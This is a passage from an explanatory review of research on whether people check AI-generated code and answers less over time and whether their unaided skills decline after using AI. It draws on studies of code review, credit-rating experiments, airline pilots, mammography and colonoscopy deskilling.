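*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how review changes over time. It analyses 196,212 pull requests from a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

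The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The table applies the human review figures to 100 pull requests before the increase and the 310 that replaced them. Its numbers are approximate.

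| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but they couldn't keep up with the volume, and the number that went through with no human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment doesn't prove careless reading, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to say. But the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so reviewing each one as thoroughly as before would have taken more work.

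Reviewers did not treat AI-written code more casually than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The fall in review is therefore more likely to come from sheer volume than from growing trust in AI code.

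The share of AI agents' code changes that go unreviewed can mislead unless it is compared with the share for human-written changes in the same projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found no recorded review for 61% of them. But in projects that also had human-written pull requests in the data, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 35% of the human ones. By the paper's counts, a human took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones.

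The reviews did differ in content. About a quarter of the human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. A programmer who tells an agent to fix a test may have examined the code closely or only seen that the test failed.

Other studies disagree about whether AI-written code gets more or less scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Salerno and colleagues cite another study that found that pull requests co-written by AI got fewer comments and were merged faster. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trust AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored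 ones, but they reported a similar range of checks for both. More rounds of review can also mean that the code had more problems, so the number of rounds is a poor guide to how carefully people read it.

At the company He and colleagues studied, there was no clear sign that lighter review let more faulty code through. The share of changes that someone later reversed stayed about the same, and programmers did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing after submitting AI-authored code. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The drop in human review was partly the company's choice. Late in the period, it began sending some pull requests through AI review and approving them automatically, so individual reviewers had no chance to check them.

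## Checking AI answers and advice over weeks and months

A coding agent has to wait until someone answers its permission prompt, but a chatbot's user doesn't have to respond to its answer. If a lawyer asks a chatbot about a notice period and then closes the window, the log is the same whether she looked up the statute, already knew the answer or simply believed what she read. To find out whether people check AI answers less over time, researchers have to measure checking directly and repeatedly in the same people.

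No study seems to have tracked how often people check AI answers over many months, so the claim that they gradually check less is still largely untested. The closest studies repeatedly measured things related to checking, and their results are mixed. In credit-rating experiments, people came to rely more on an AI's advice, which is consistent with the claim. But a panel of about 1,000 Americans became less willing to delegate tasks to AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity always increases reliance.

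### Following advice more closely with practice

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, ran two main and four supplementary studies, each with three sessions. Participants rated the creditworthiness of companies with advice from an AI that could rate them more accurately. They made a first estimate, saw the AI's advice, and then chose whether to revise. The researchers' summary, Journal of Management Studies' *The Confidence Equation*, reports that over 30 rounds participants' first estimates moved closer to the AI's advice, they relied more on the advice, and their ratings became more accurate. They never deferred to the AI completely, and most final ratings fell between the person's first estimate and the advice.

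A common way to measure reliance in such experiments is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

reliance = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first rates a company at 50, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved halfway to the advice, so her reliance is 0.5. If the advice is 90 and she settles on 60, her estimate moves further, but her reliance is only 0.25. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that people were more likely to revise an estimate that was far from the AI's, but relied proportionally less on the advice when they did.

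Participants had to make their own estimate before they saw the AI's advice, so they couldn't skip the comparison that protects an expert from a wrong output. Their growing reliance on the AI is therefore not evidence that they checked less. They saw feedback on how accurate they and the AI were. Since the AI was better, they had good reason to follow it more, and those who moved further towards its advice made smaller errors. The experiments show that people can learn to rely on a good adviser when they see outcomes, but not what happens when people never find out who was right.

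The change in people's first estimates may matter more for checking than the change in their reliance on the AI. Suppose a company deserves a rating of 60 and the AI wrongly gives it 70. A new user who estimates 62 sees an 8-point gap and may look again. If months of reading the AI's ratings mis-skill her, so that she weighs debt as the AI does and estimates 68, the gap is only 2 points and she probably accepts the error.

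However, people's first estimates would also move towards an accurate AI's ratings if they were getting better at rating companies. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could look at the companies that the AI rates wrongly. For these companies, first estimates should move towards the AI's rating if people are copying it, and away from it if they are learning the task.

Other information can also keep a first estimate from moving towards the AI's. Participants' first estimates were less similar to the AI's advice when Lee and colleagues gave them the company's credit score from the previous year. But participants followed the advice more if last year's score was close to it. If an AI bases its rating largely on last year's score, a loan officer who uses that score as a second opinion does little to check the rating.

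### Becoming less willing to delegate

The panel of Americans is much larger, and it followed people's ordinary use of AI. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes six waves of surveys about two months apart, from late 2024 to mid-2025. The number of participants fell from 1,007 in the first wave to 434 in the last. In every wave, participants reported how comfortable they were delegating various tasks to AI, how much they trusted their favourite AI system and how much they relied on AI, according to the study's codebook, IWM's *Database API Reference*.

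WRKdefined's *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI*, a podcast network's summary of what appears to be the same study, reports that willingness to delegate fell over the ten months. It fell markedly for personal tasks but stayed fairly stable for professional writing. WRKdefined interprets this as people learning where AI is useful, rather than simply getting used to it. The summary gives no figures, so the size of the fall is unclear.

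The heavy dropout alone could make average willingness appear to fall. Suppose that in the first wave, the 434 people who stayed to the end averaged 3.0 on a five-point willingness scale, and the 573 who later left averaged 3.4. The overall average would fall from about 3.2 to 3.0 even if nobody changed their mind. Ehrhardt's planned analyses of trust and delegation avoid this problem by comparing each person's answers with that person's own average, but they can't show how the people who left would have changed.

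An average can also hide opposite changes among individuals. Someone who has saved hours of work with AI may delegate more to it each month, while a colleague who had to apologise for an AI-written email may delegate less. If the first person also stops checking the AI's work, they could make more errors even as the group's average willingness to delegate falls.

Even a real fall in willingness to delegate would not show that people check more. Whether to use AI for a task and whether to check its output are separate decisions, and a change in the first can alter the overall checking rate by itself. Suppose a manager uses AI for 60 work emails a month, of which she checks 30%, and for 40 personal letters, of which she checks 90%. Overall, she checks 54% of her AI-written texts. If she goes back to writing the letters herself, her checking rate drops to 30%, although she checks her work emails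 as often as before.

*A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* found that ChatGPT use among 222 Dutch students fell significantly over eight months. Exposure to AI therefore doesn't always grow, but a student who asks ChatGPT fewer questions may check the answers more, less or just as often.

### Looking things up elsewhere

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, came closer to measuring how people check AI answers. They surveyed students and academic staff at a German university campus three times, two to three months apart, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each time, participants answered questions about their AI use and worked on four mathematical problems, with the option of using ChatGPT. Those who used it said whether they thought its solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

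By the third wave, 96% of participants used AI daily, up from 52%, and their average rating of its reliability had risen from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale. Hümmer and colleagues report that people stayed confident in AI's solutions but were less confident that they could prove the solutions to harder problems correct. This finding bears more on the detection rate *d* than on the checking rate *v*. Participants rated their own confidence, and nobody tested whether they could find errors in wrong solutions.

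Accuracy in the study fell from 95% to 48% across four problems of increasing difficulty, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem. This fall is easy to mistake for a decline over time.

Participants' descriptions of how they solve difficult problems are more informative about checking. They chose from a list of sequences, such as thinking first, then searching the internet, then asking ChatGPT. Of those whose sequence explicitly included ChatGPT, 3 out of 5 also used the internet in the first wave, 11 out of 22 in the second, and 12 out of 15 in the third. So there is no sign that these people stopped consulting other sources as they used AI more. But most of them searched the internet before asking ChatGPT, when they had no AI answer to check. Only 2 people in the second wave and 3 in the third searched straight after asking it.

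These samples are too small to support a conclusion about change in either direction. With just over 20 people in a wave, a share near one half has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points. The participants also changed between waves. At least 15 of the 36 people in the second wave were new, and students made up 61% of the later samples, compared with 43% of the first. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe their results as exploratory.

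The share of people who used AI to check whether something was correct also rose, from 52% to 70%. This may help when a person checks her own calculation, but if she asks a chatbot to confirm its own answer, it may repeat the mistake.

### How often people open the sources

Many chatbots now link to sources, so researchers can record whether people open them instead of relying on self-reports. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students hovered over and clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at rates of only about 22% and 12%. Most students were nonetheless satisfied with the answers.

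Whether 12% is low depends partly on what it is a percentage of. In the same paper, ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If the students clicked on 12% of these references, they opened about one source per answer, which may be enough to check a simple fact. If they clicked on a reference in 12% of answers, they opened no sources for the other 88%. The students may also have already known some of the answers, since one question was why leaves change colour in autumn.

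Whichever reading is right, the study can't show a decline, because it didn't measure the same students again once they had more experience. A student who opens one source in ten today may have opened half of them last year, or none. The closest evidence comparing new and experienced users comes from coding agents, where experienced users more often let the agent act without asking for approval.

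### What one-off surveys can and can't show

When researchers ask people whether they check AI output, most say yes. *The hype surrounding generative AI is levelling off*, a German survey by the digital research institute bidt, reports that 70% of professional users said they critically review AI results. *Verification Without Distrust* surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, and 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. These figures are hard to compare with click rates, because a person who rereads an answer and finds it plausible may honestly say she double-checked it.

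The second survey also found almost no correlation between how much people trust a chatbot's answers and how much they say they check them (*r* = 0.01). The usual explanation for declining checking is that trust leads people to check less, but in that case one might expect a clearly negative correlation.

But the result is sensitive to five participants who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" throughout appears both to trust the chatbot fully and to check it constantly, which pushes the correlation upwards. Without these five people, the correlation was −0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.04), which is still compatible with no relationship, but also with a modest negative one.

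The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and a single question captures an attitude or habit imprecisely. Random errors in the answers make a correlation look weaker than it is:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the trust question × reliability of the checking question).

Reliability here means the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between people. If it were 0.5 for both questions, an observed correlation of −0.12 would correspond to a true one of −0.24. The paper states that it has not proved that trust and checking are independent.

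Even if a precisely measured correlation between trust and checking across people were zero, each person could still check less as her trust grows. Suppose Anna's trust rises from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale over a year, and Ben's rises from 2 to 3. Both check 60% of answers at the start and 50% at the end. A survey at either time would show that Anna trusts the chatbot more than Ben and checks just as much, so trust would seem unrelated to checking. But over the year, both came to trust it more and check it less. Comparing people can miss this change because they differ in other ways, such as how much a wrong answer would harm them.

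Surveys that ask whether people think less when they use AI don't show whether their effort declines over weeks and months. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, which covered self-reported reductions in cognitive effort and the effects of confidence. A consultant who says she puts less effort into a report when she uses AI is comparing work with AI and work without it, and she may have put in equally little effort the first time she used AI. If people who are confident in AI report thinking less critically, their confidence may have made them less careful, or they may dislike checking and have persuaded themselves that the AI is reliable.

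Using AI may also make people feel knowledgeable before they are. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which surveyed 5,154 US adults in the summer of 2026, concludes that use appears to raise confidence considerably faster than knowledge. If so, people who use AI a lot may feel safe skipping checks without having learned where it makes errors. But confident people may also be more eager to use AI, and comparing heavier and lighter users could not distinguish between these explanations.

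### What clinical records could show

Hospitals are a promising place to look for a decline in checking, because clinical software can record whether a doctor accepted or overrode each recommendation. But no published studies seem to follow the same clinicians' responses to AI advice for months and also establish which advice was wrong. Without knowing which advice was wrong, it is very hard to interpret a rising acceptance rate.

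Suppose a doctor receives 1,000 drug dose recommendations from AI software, of which 50 are wrong. In her first months with the software, she overrides 120 of them. A year later, she overrides only 70 of another 1,000. The table shows two ways this drop could happen.

| | First months | Later, if she judges better | Later, if she checks less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations she overrides (of 50) | 40 | 40 | 10 |
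| Correct recommendations she overrides (of 950) | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| Acceptance rate | 88% | 93% | 93% |

The hospital's log would show the same rise in acceptance, from 88% to 93%, whether she has become a better judge or is checking less. If her judgment has improved, she catches as many errors as before and makes fewer needless changes, but if she is checking less, she misses 40 errors instead of 10. Only an independent audit of the recommendations would show which has happened.

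A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are checking carefully either, because a doctor who gets many irrelevant warnings may dismiss them all without reading them. If doctors check less, they could therefore accept a smaller share of warnings, but they would probably accept a larger share of suggested doses or diagnoses.

### Years in the profession and months with the tool

An "experienced user" can be someone with long experience of the work or of the AI. A radiologist who has read X-rays for twenty years may have started using AI last week, while a second-year trainee may have used it every day since she began. Years in the profession mainly affect how well a person can check and how well she knows where errors tend to occur, while months with the tool affect how reliable she thinks it is and whether she accepts its output out of habit. The claim that habit erodes checking is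 about months with the tool, so comparing senior and junior staff does not test it.

Comparing long-standing users of an AI with new users can suggest a decline in checking that never happened. Suppose senior radiologists check 40% of the AI's readings and junior ones check 60%, however long they have used it. A hospital gives the software to its senior staff first, so 80% of long-standing users are senior, compared with 20% of new users. Long-standing users then check 44% of readings on average, and new users check 56%. It looks as if people check less after a year with the AI, but the difference comes entirely from the mix of senior and junior staff in each group.

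The credit-rating experiments give some evidence that experience of the work matters. Lee and colleagues found that people's responses to a large gap between their estimate and the AI's depended on their experience in making decisions. They got broadly similar results with full-time employees, and they suggest that professional experience reduces people's attachment to their first estimate without removing it. But participants gained practice at rating companies and exposure to the AI at the same time. To separate the effects, a study would need to compare them with people who practise for just as long without the AI.

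Some commercial surveys compare people by how long they have used AI. In PYMNTS's *The End of Casual AI*, 33% of newcomers said AI had fully or mostly replaced their previous way of doing things, compared with 38% of people who had used it for at least a year. Replacing an old method may remove a check, since someone who no longer uses a search engine has no search results to compare with the AI's answer. But the two groups contain different people, and those who disliked AI may have given up early. If a fifth of the newcomers who still used their old method stopped using AI within a year and nobody else changed, the share among the remaining users would rise from 33% to 38%.

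Following the same people avoids that problem, but other things change while they get used to the tool. Over a year, a radiologist also gains professional experience, and the software may be updated several times. If a hospital introduced the AI to everyone on the same day, it could not tell whether people check less because they are used to the AI, the AI has improved or the department has become busier. It could avoid this by choosing at random which departments start first and which start a year later. When the later departments start, radiologists of similar seniority would be using the same version of the software, some for the first time and others after twelve months of daily use. If those who had used it for a year checked fewer readings of the same kind, their time with the tool would be the likely cause.

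## How unaided performance can fall after working with AI

A radiologist who checks every AI reading still depends on her own ability to read the image. Suppose her hospital switches the AI off after a year, and she finds fewer tumours than she did before she first used it. She may have lost skill, but there are two other possible explanations.

One explanation is that she can read images as well as ever but now puts less attention or effort into it. The other is that her way of working relies on having the software. For a year she may have studied the areas it marked and glanced at the rest, so without the marks she glances at everything. She may be trying as hard as before, but her routine leaves out the step of picking out areas to study, which the software used to do.

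### What each cause predicts

The three causes should differ in how quickly performance falls, how quickly it recovers and which parts of the task suffer.

| Cause | When performance falls | When it recovers | What suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill decays for lack of practice | Over months or years | After renewed practice | The skills that the AI took over, especially mental ones |
| The person withdraws attention or effort | Within minutes | As soon as she has a reason to try | Long searches and hard problems |
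| The person works as if the tool were on | After she has adapted to the tool, perhaps in weeks | Once she puts the missing step back | The steps that the tool did, such as deciding where to look |

These predictions follow from the causes, and their timings are rough. The causes can also reinforce each other. A radiologist who stops making the effort to search images thoroughly gets less practice, so after some years she may also lose the skill.

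If a radiologist finds fewer tumours on her own after working with AI, a hospital could investigate why by testing what restores her performance. If she finds as many as she used to when she knows an examiner will score her readings, she has not lost the skill. If a reminder to search the whole image is enough, the problem was her routine. If neither helps but a month of practice does, her skill had probably decayed.

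### How skills fade without practice

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft is and recognising that something is abnormal (Casner, Geven and colleagues, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). Research on other skills has also found that skills decay more after a period of disuse if they demand more mental effort and less physical skill (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, 2024).

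Airline pilots still fly, but computers do much of the work. To see how this affects their skills, Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience, most of it in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots were still fairly good at flying by hand, though only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which control inputs to make. During the arrival and the approach to the runway, they kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude about as well without these aids as with them. They had more trouble in a missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. Pilots strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds without the flight director and from 2 of 32 with it, according to the paper's table, though its text appears to reverse these counts.

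The pilots did much worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues had them navigate with radio beacons instead of the computer that normally guides the aircraft along its route. All 16 had learned this in their early training, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune the equipment and fly to the beacon, but 7 misjudged where to break off the approach, 6 did not fly the published heading afterwards, and 3 descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

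The pilots kept their hand-eye skills but struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next, which is the pattern we would expect from decay. However, Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so we can't tell how many of these errors the same pilots would have made twenty years earlier. The pilots also had a copilot who had been told not to offer advice, and most of them didn't know the airport they were flying into.

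Some of the errors may have come from inattention during the test. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (*r* = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped habitually following the aircraft's progress when the computer was navigating, and so lost the skill. But a pilot whose mind wanders during a test can also miss a turn he knows how to make. The correlation is also very imprecise because there were only 16 pilots (95% confidence interval about 0.09 to 0.83).

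In another part of the test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument faults, then introduced some. When one altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 5 didn't compare it with the other altimeters, and all 5 strayed from their assigned altitude. Those pilots may have forgotten how to diagnose a fault. They may also have expected a serious fault to set off a warning, since they had good reason to believe the warning system was on.

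More direct signs of forgetting come from office work. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study, by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, of accountants who had used automated software that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Someone who has forgotten how to do a task is unlikely to manage it just by trying harder.

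### Whether AI could speed up decay without people noticing

Macnamara and colleagues argue that AI assistants are likely to erode skill more than older automation did. An autopilot mostly follows fixed rules and hands control back when conditions become abnormal. AI assistants take over more of the judgment, such as recognising a pattern in an image or recommending what to do next. Because mental skills decay faster than physical ones, relying on AI for judgment should erode skill more than letting automation handle the controls.

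They also argue that experts may not notice the loss. A surgeon who hasn't operated for a year knows that she is out of practice, but one who has operated successfully every week with an AI assistant may not ask how well she would have done alone.

Good results with AI can hide a loss of skill. Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of tumours alone, the AI finds 90%, their misses are unrelated, and she never overrules the AI when it correctly marks a tumour. Together they miss 20% × 10% = 2% of tumours. If she later finds only 60% alone, they miss 40% × 10% = 4%. Out of 50 tumours a year, together they would miss two instead of one, but alone she would miss 20 instead of 10. She is unlikely to notice one extra missed tumour a year, particularly if the patient has no symptoms for years.

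The argument depends on AI replacing practice. A radiologist who writes down her own reading before she sees the AI's gets about as much practice as she did without AI, so there is little reason to expect her skill to decay. The argument also relies heavily on studies of pilots. When Macnamara and colleagues published it in 2024, they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill.

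### Searching less when help is expected

People may look less carefully if they expect a computer to catch what they miss. Software for reading mammograms can show its marks from the start, or only after the reader has searched the image alone. Du-Crow and colleagues (2020) suggested that showing the marks afterwards gives readers a "safety net", so they search less thoroughly the first time. But in the experiments in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched first and then always saw the marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw them from the start, and raised no more false alarms.

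This result is evidence against the idea that people search less well when they expect marks later than when they see them from the start. People may still search less thoroughly when they expect help than when they expect none. To test that, researchers could tell a random half of readers that marks will follow, tell the other half that they won't, and compare the two groups' first readings. Searching alone first also had a drawback. When the software had correctly marked a cancer, people who had already searched alone still missed it 11% of the time, compared with 6% for people who saw the marks at once. Some of them may have been reluctant to change their first answer.

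Eye movements could help show whether a doctor is paying less attention or has changed how she searches. In *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* (2022), Sivananthan, Ahmed and colleagues review studies in which certain gaze patterns went with higher polyp detection rates. If a doctor who used to scan the whole screen now keeps her eyes near the centre and waits for the software to mark anything at the edge, her search routine has changed. If she still scans everything but her gaze drifts more as the day goes on, waning attention is the better explanation. Researchers would need to record her gaze with the software switched off, because looking at the marks when they are on screen may be sensible.

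Doctors often explain the decline in terms of attention and effort too. In a Polish study, doctors who had begun using AI found fewer growths when they worked without it. The researchers suggested that such tools can make clinicians less motivated and less focused, according to Scientific American, but the number of growths found doesn't measure how hard the doctors were looking.

### Giving up sooner after getting answers from AI

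The best evidence that unaided performance can fall quickly comes from three randomised experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,222 people online and analysed data from 1,058. Participants first worked on practice problems, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then took the chatbot away and gave everyone the same three test problems. The session took about 15 minutes.

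| Experiment | Solved with no AI beforehand | Solved after using AI | Skipped with no AI beforehand | Skipped after using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

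The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could meet this requirement by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a pretest taken without AI, and the gap in solved problems was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first.

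It is less clear that lack of effort explains the gap. In the second experiment, skipped problems counted as wrong. Of the problems they attempted, people who had used AI solved about 79% and the others about 83%, so most of the 6-point gap would probably remain even if both groups had skipped equally often.

Missed practice could explain much of the remaining difference. People without AI had just worked through 11 fraction problems and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, while many people with AI had let it solve the problems. One of the three test problems had also appeared in the practice set, so people without AI had already tried to solve it. They may have done better because they had just improved, even if nobody in the AI group had become worse. A person who has practised less may also skip a problem because she expects to fail, so skipping doesn't measure effort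 alone.

The losses were concentrated among people who used the chatbot to get answers. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly used it this way.

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all, by their own account | 37 | 89% | 7% |
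| No access to AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the chatbot, so the differences between these groups may partly reflect existing differences between the people in them. Those who ignored it did much better than those who never had access, and an unused chatbot is unlikely to have caused that. More likely, people who were good at fractions or keen to do them saw no need for help, although the groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly.

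The randomised comparison still gives some support to the claim that asking for answers causes the loss. If access to AI made no difference to people who used it for hints or not at all, the overall 6-point loss came entirely from the 61% who asked for answers. Their loss would be 6 / 0.61, or about 10 points, close to the 12-point gap between them and people without access.

Liu and colleagues also report that people who asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the test than on the pretest. The drop doesn't show that they lost ability, because the pretest problems took one step each, while two of the three test problems took more.

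The researchers offer two explanations for why people persist less. Getting answers in seconds may change how long people feel a problem should take, making work without AI seem more laborious. People who let AI do the hard parts also never find out what they could have managed themselves. The experiments tested neither explanation. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so people could easily stop trying. If people who had used AI caught up once they were paid for each correct answer, that would suggest they had been trying less hard, whereas if they stayed behind, missed practice would be the better explanation.

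Everyone took the test immediately after losing access to the chatbot, so the effect may have lasted minutes or much longer. Fifteen minutes of fractions is also very different from a year of reading X-rays, so the result may not apply to radiologists.

### A month of judging news with AI

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), a four-week study at the MIT Media Lab, had 67 people judge whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a persuasive chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot. The repeated sessions make it possible to compare a short-lived fall in unaided performance with a lasting one.

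With the chatbot's help, people's accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average within a session. But their accuracy on new items they judged alone afterwards was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

Both scores come from the end of a session, just after people had used the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the difference as a fall from before the study started. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7), which is not statistically significant.

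If people had lost the ability to spot fake news, they should have done worse both before and after using the chatbot. Their performance fell more after using it, which suggests a temporary effect, and Rani and colleagues mention short-term dependency and fatigue. Each session took about 40 minutes, with up to nine rounds of conversation about each of four items. In the later sessions, people also judged six items at the end instead of four, though the two extra items didn't count towards the result. By the third session, some people may simply have wanted to finish. But the confidence interval for the change at the start of the session includes a fall of 15 points, so a lasting loss remains possible.

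The study had no group that judged news for a month without AI, so it can't show that the chatbot caused either fall. People might have become just as bored or tired after discussing the items with another person or reading about them alone.

The items may also have been harder in the last session. Rani and colleagues drew them from a pool of only 49 and do not describe matching their difficulty across weeks. If each person received a new random selection every time, differences in difficulty would mostly average out over 67 people. But if everyone saw the same items in a given week, replacing a fake that 90% of people recognise with one that 30% recognise would lower average accuracy on four items by 15 points.

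Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, while accuracy on real ones stayed about the same. If participants had only become more inclined to call items real, they would also have judged more of the real ones correctly. They didn't, so they seem to have become worse at telling real items from fakes, or to have faced more convincing fakes.

The study also fits the argument that people may not notice when they lose skill. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as "progressive learners", who came to feel that the chatbot was teaching them to identify false news, even though average accuracy across all 67 fell after they used it. However, these 18 may have been among those who did not get worse.

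### Direct evidence and inference

Of the three causes, withdrawn effort has the most direct evidence involving AI. In two of the three experiments by Liu and colleagues, people randomly assigned to use AI skipped significantly more problems minutes later. That was far too soon for an established skill to have decayed, though missed practice may explain part of the difference. The evidence for withdrawn attention is weaker, since the mammogram experiments did not support the safety-net idea and the news study had no comparison group.

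Good evidence shows that mental skills decay when people stop using them altogether, as the pilots did for four months in 1971. The evidence from the 747 pilots and the accountants only indirectly suggests that the same happens to people who keep working with automation. It is plausible that this extends to AI, but that is a further inference, and neither the study of fraction problems nor the news study shows that anyone lost an established skill.

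The idea that people work as if the tool were still on rests mostly on inference. The pilots' failure to compare their altimeters is consistent with it, but also with skill decay. To separate the causes, researchers could measure professionals' unaided performance before they start using an AI system, then switch the system off after a year. They could then offer a random third a reward for accuracy, give another third a checklist of the steps the software used to do, and give the rest neither. If several weeks of practice restored people's earlier scores but neither the reward nor the checklist did, that would be much stronger evidence of deskilling than a drop on the first day without AI.

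## Clinicians' performance without AI after they have used it

The most direct measurements of how well qualified doctors perform without AI after months of using it come from colonoscopy. The doctor, called an endoscopist, passes a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel and looks for polyps in the video. AI software can analyse the same video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

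Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate (ADR) because nobody knows how many growths a doctor misses. The ADR is the share of colonoscopies in which an endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. A higher ADR is associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

Three studies have compared doctors' unassisted detection rates before and after they started using AI. The Polish study found a clear fall, while the Japanese and Norwegian studies found none.

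### A fall at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so in the later period the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

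All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

| | Before AI | Later, on days without AI | Later, on days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Colonoscopies with an adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| ADR | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

When clinicians worked without AI after having used it, their adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 6.0 percentage points lower than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

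The doctors had found adenomas in about 28 of every 100 patients, but later found them in about 22. If the two groups of patients were equally likely to have adenomas, then in 6 of every 100 later patients, or about 39 of the 648, the doctors missed adenomas they would have found a few months earlier. Few of these patients would have developed cancer as a result, because most adenomas never become cancerous.

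The doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance. The study therefore can't show whether they would have recovered if they had stopped using AI permanently.

### Whether the doctors changed or the patients did

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, shortly after the software arrived. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. If those patients had fewer adenomas than usual, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

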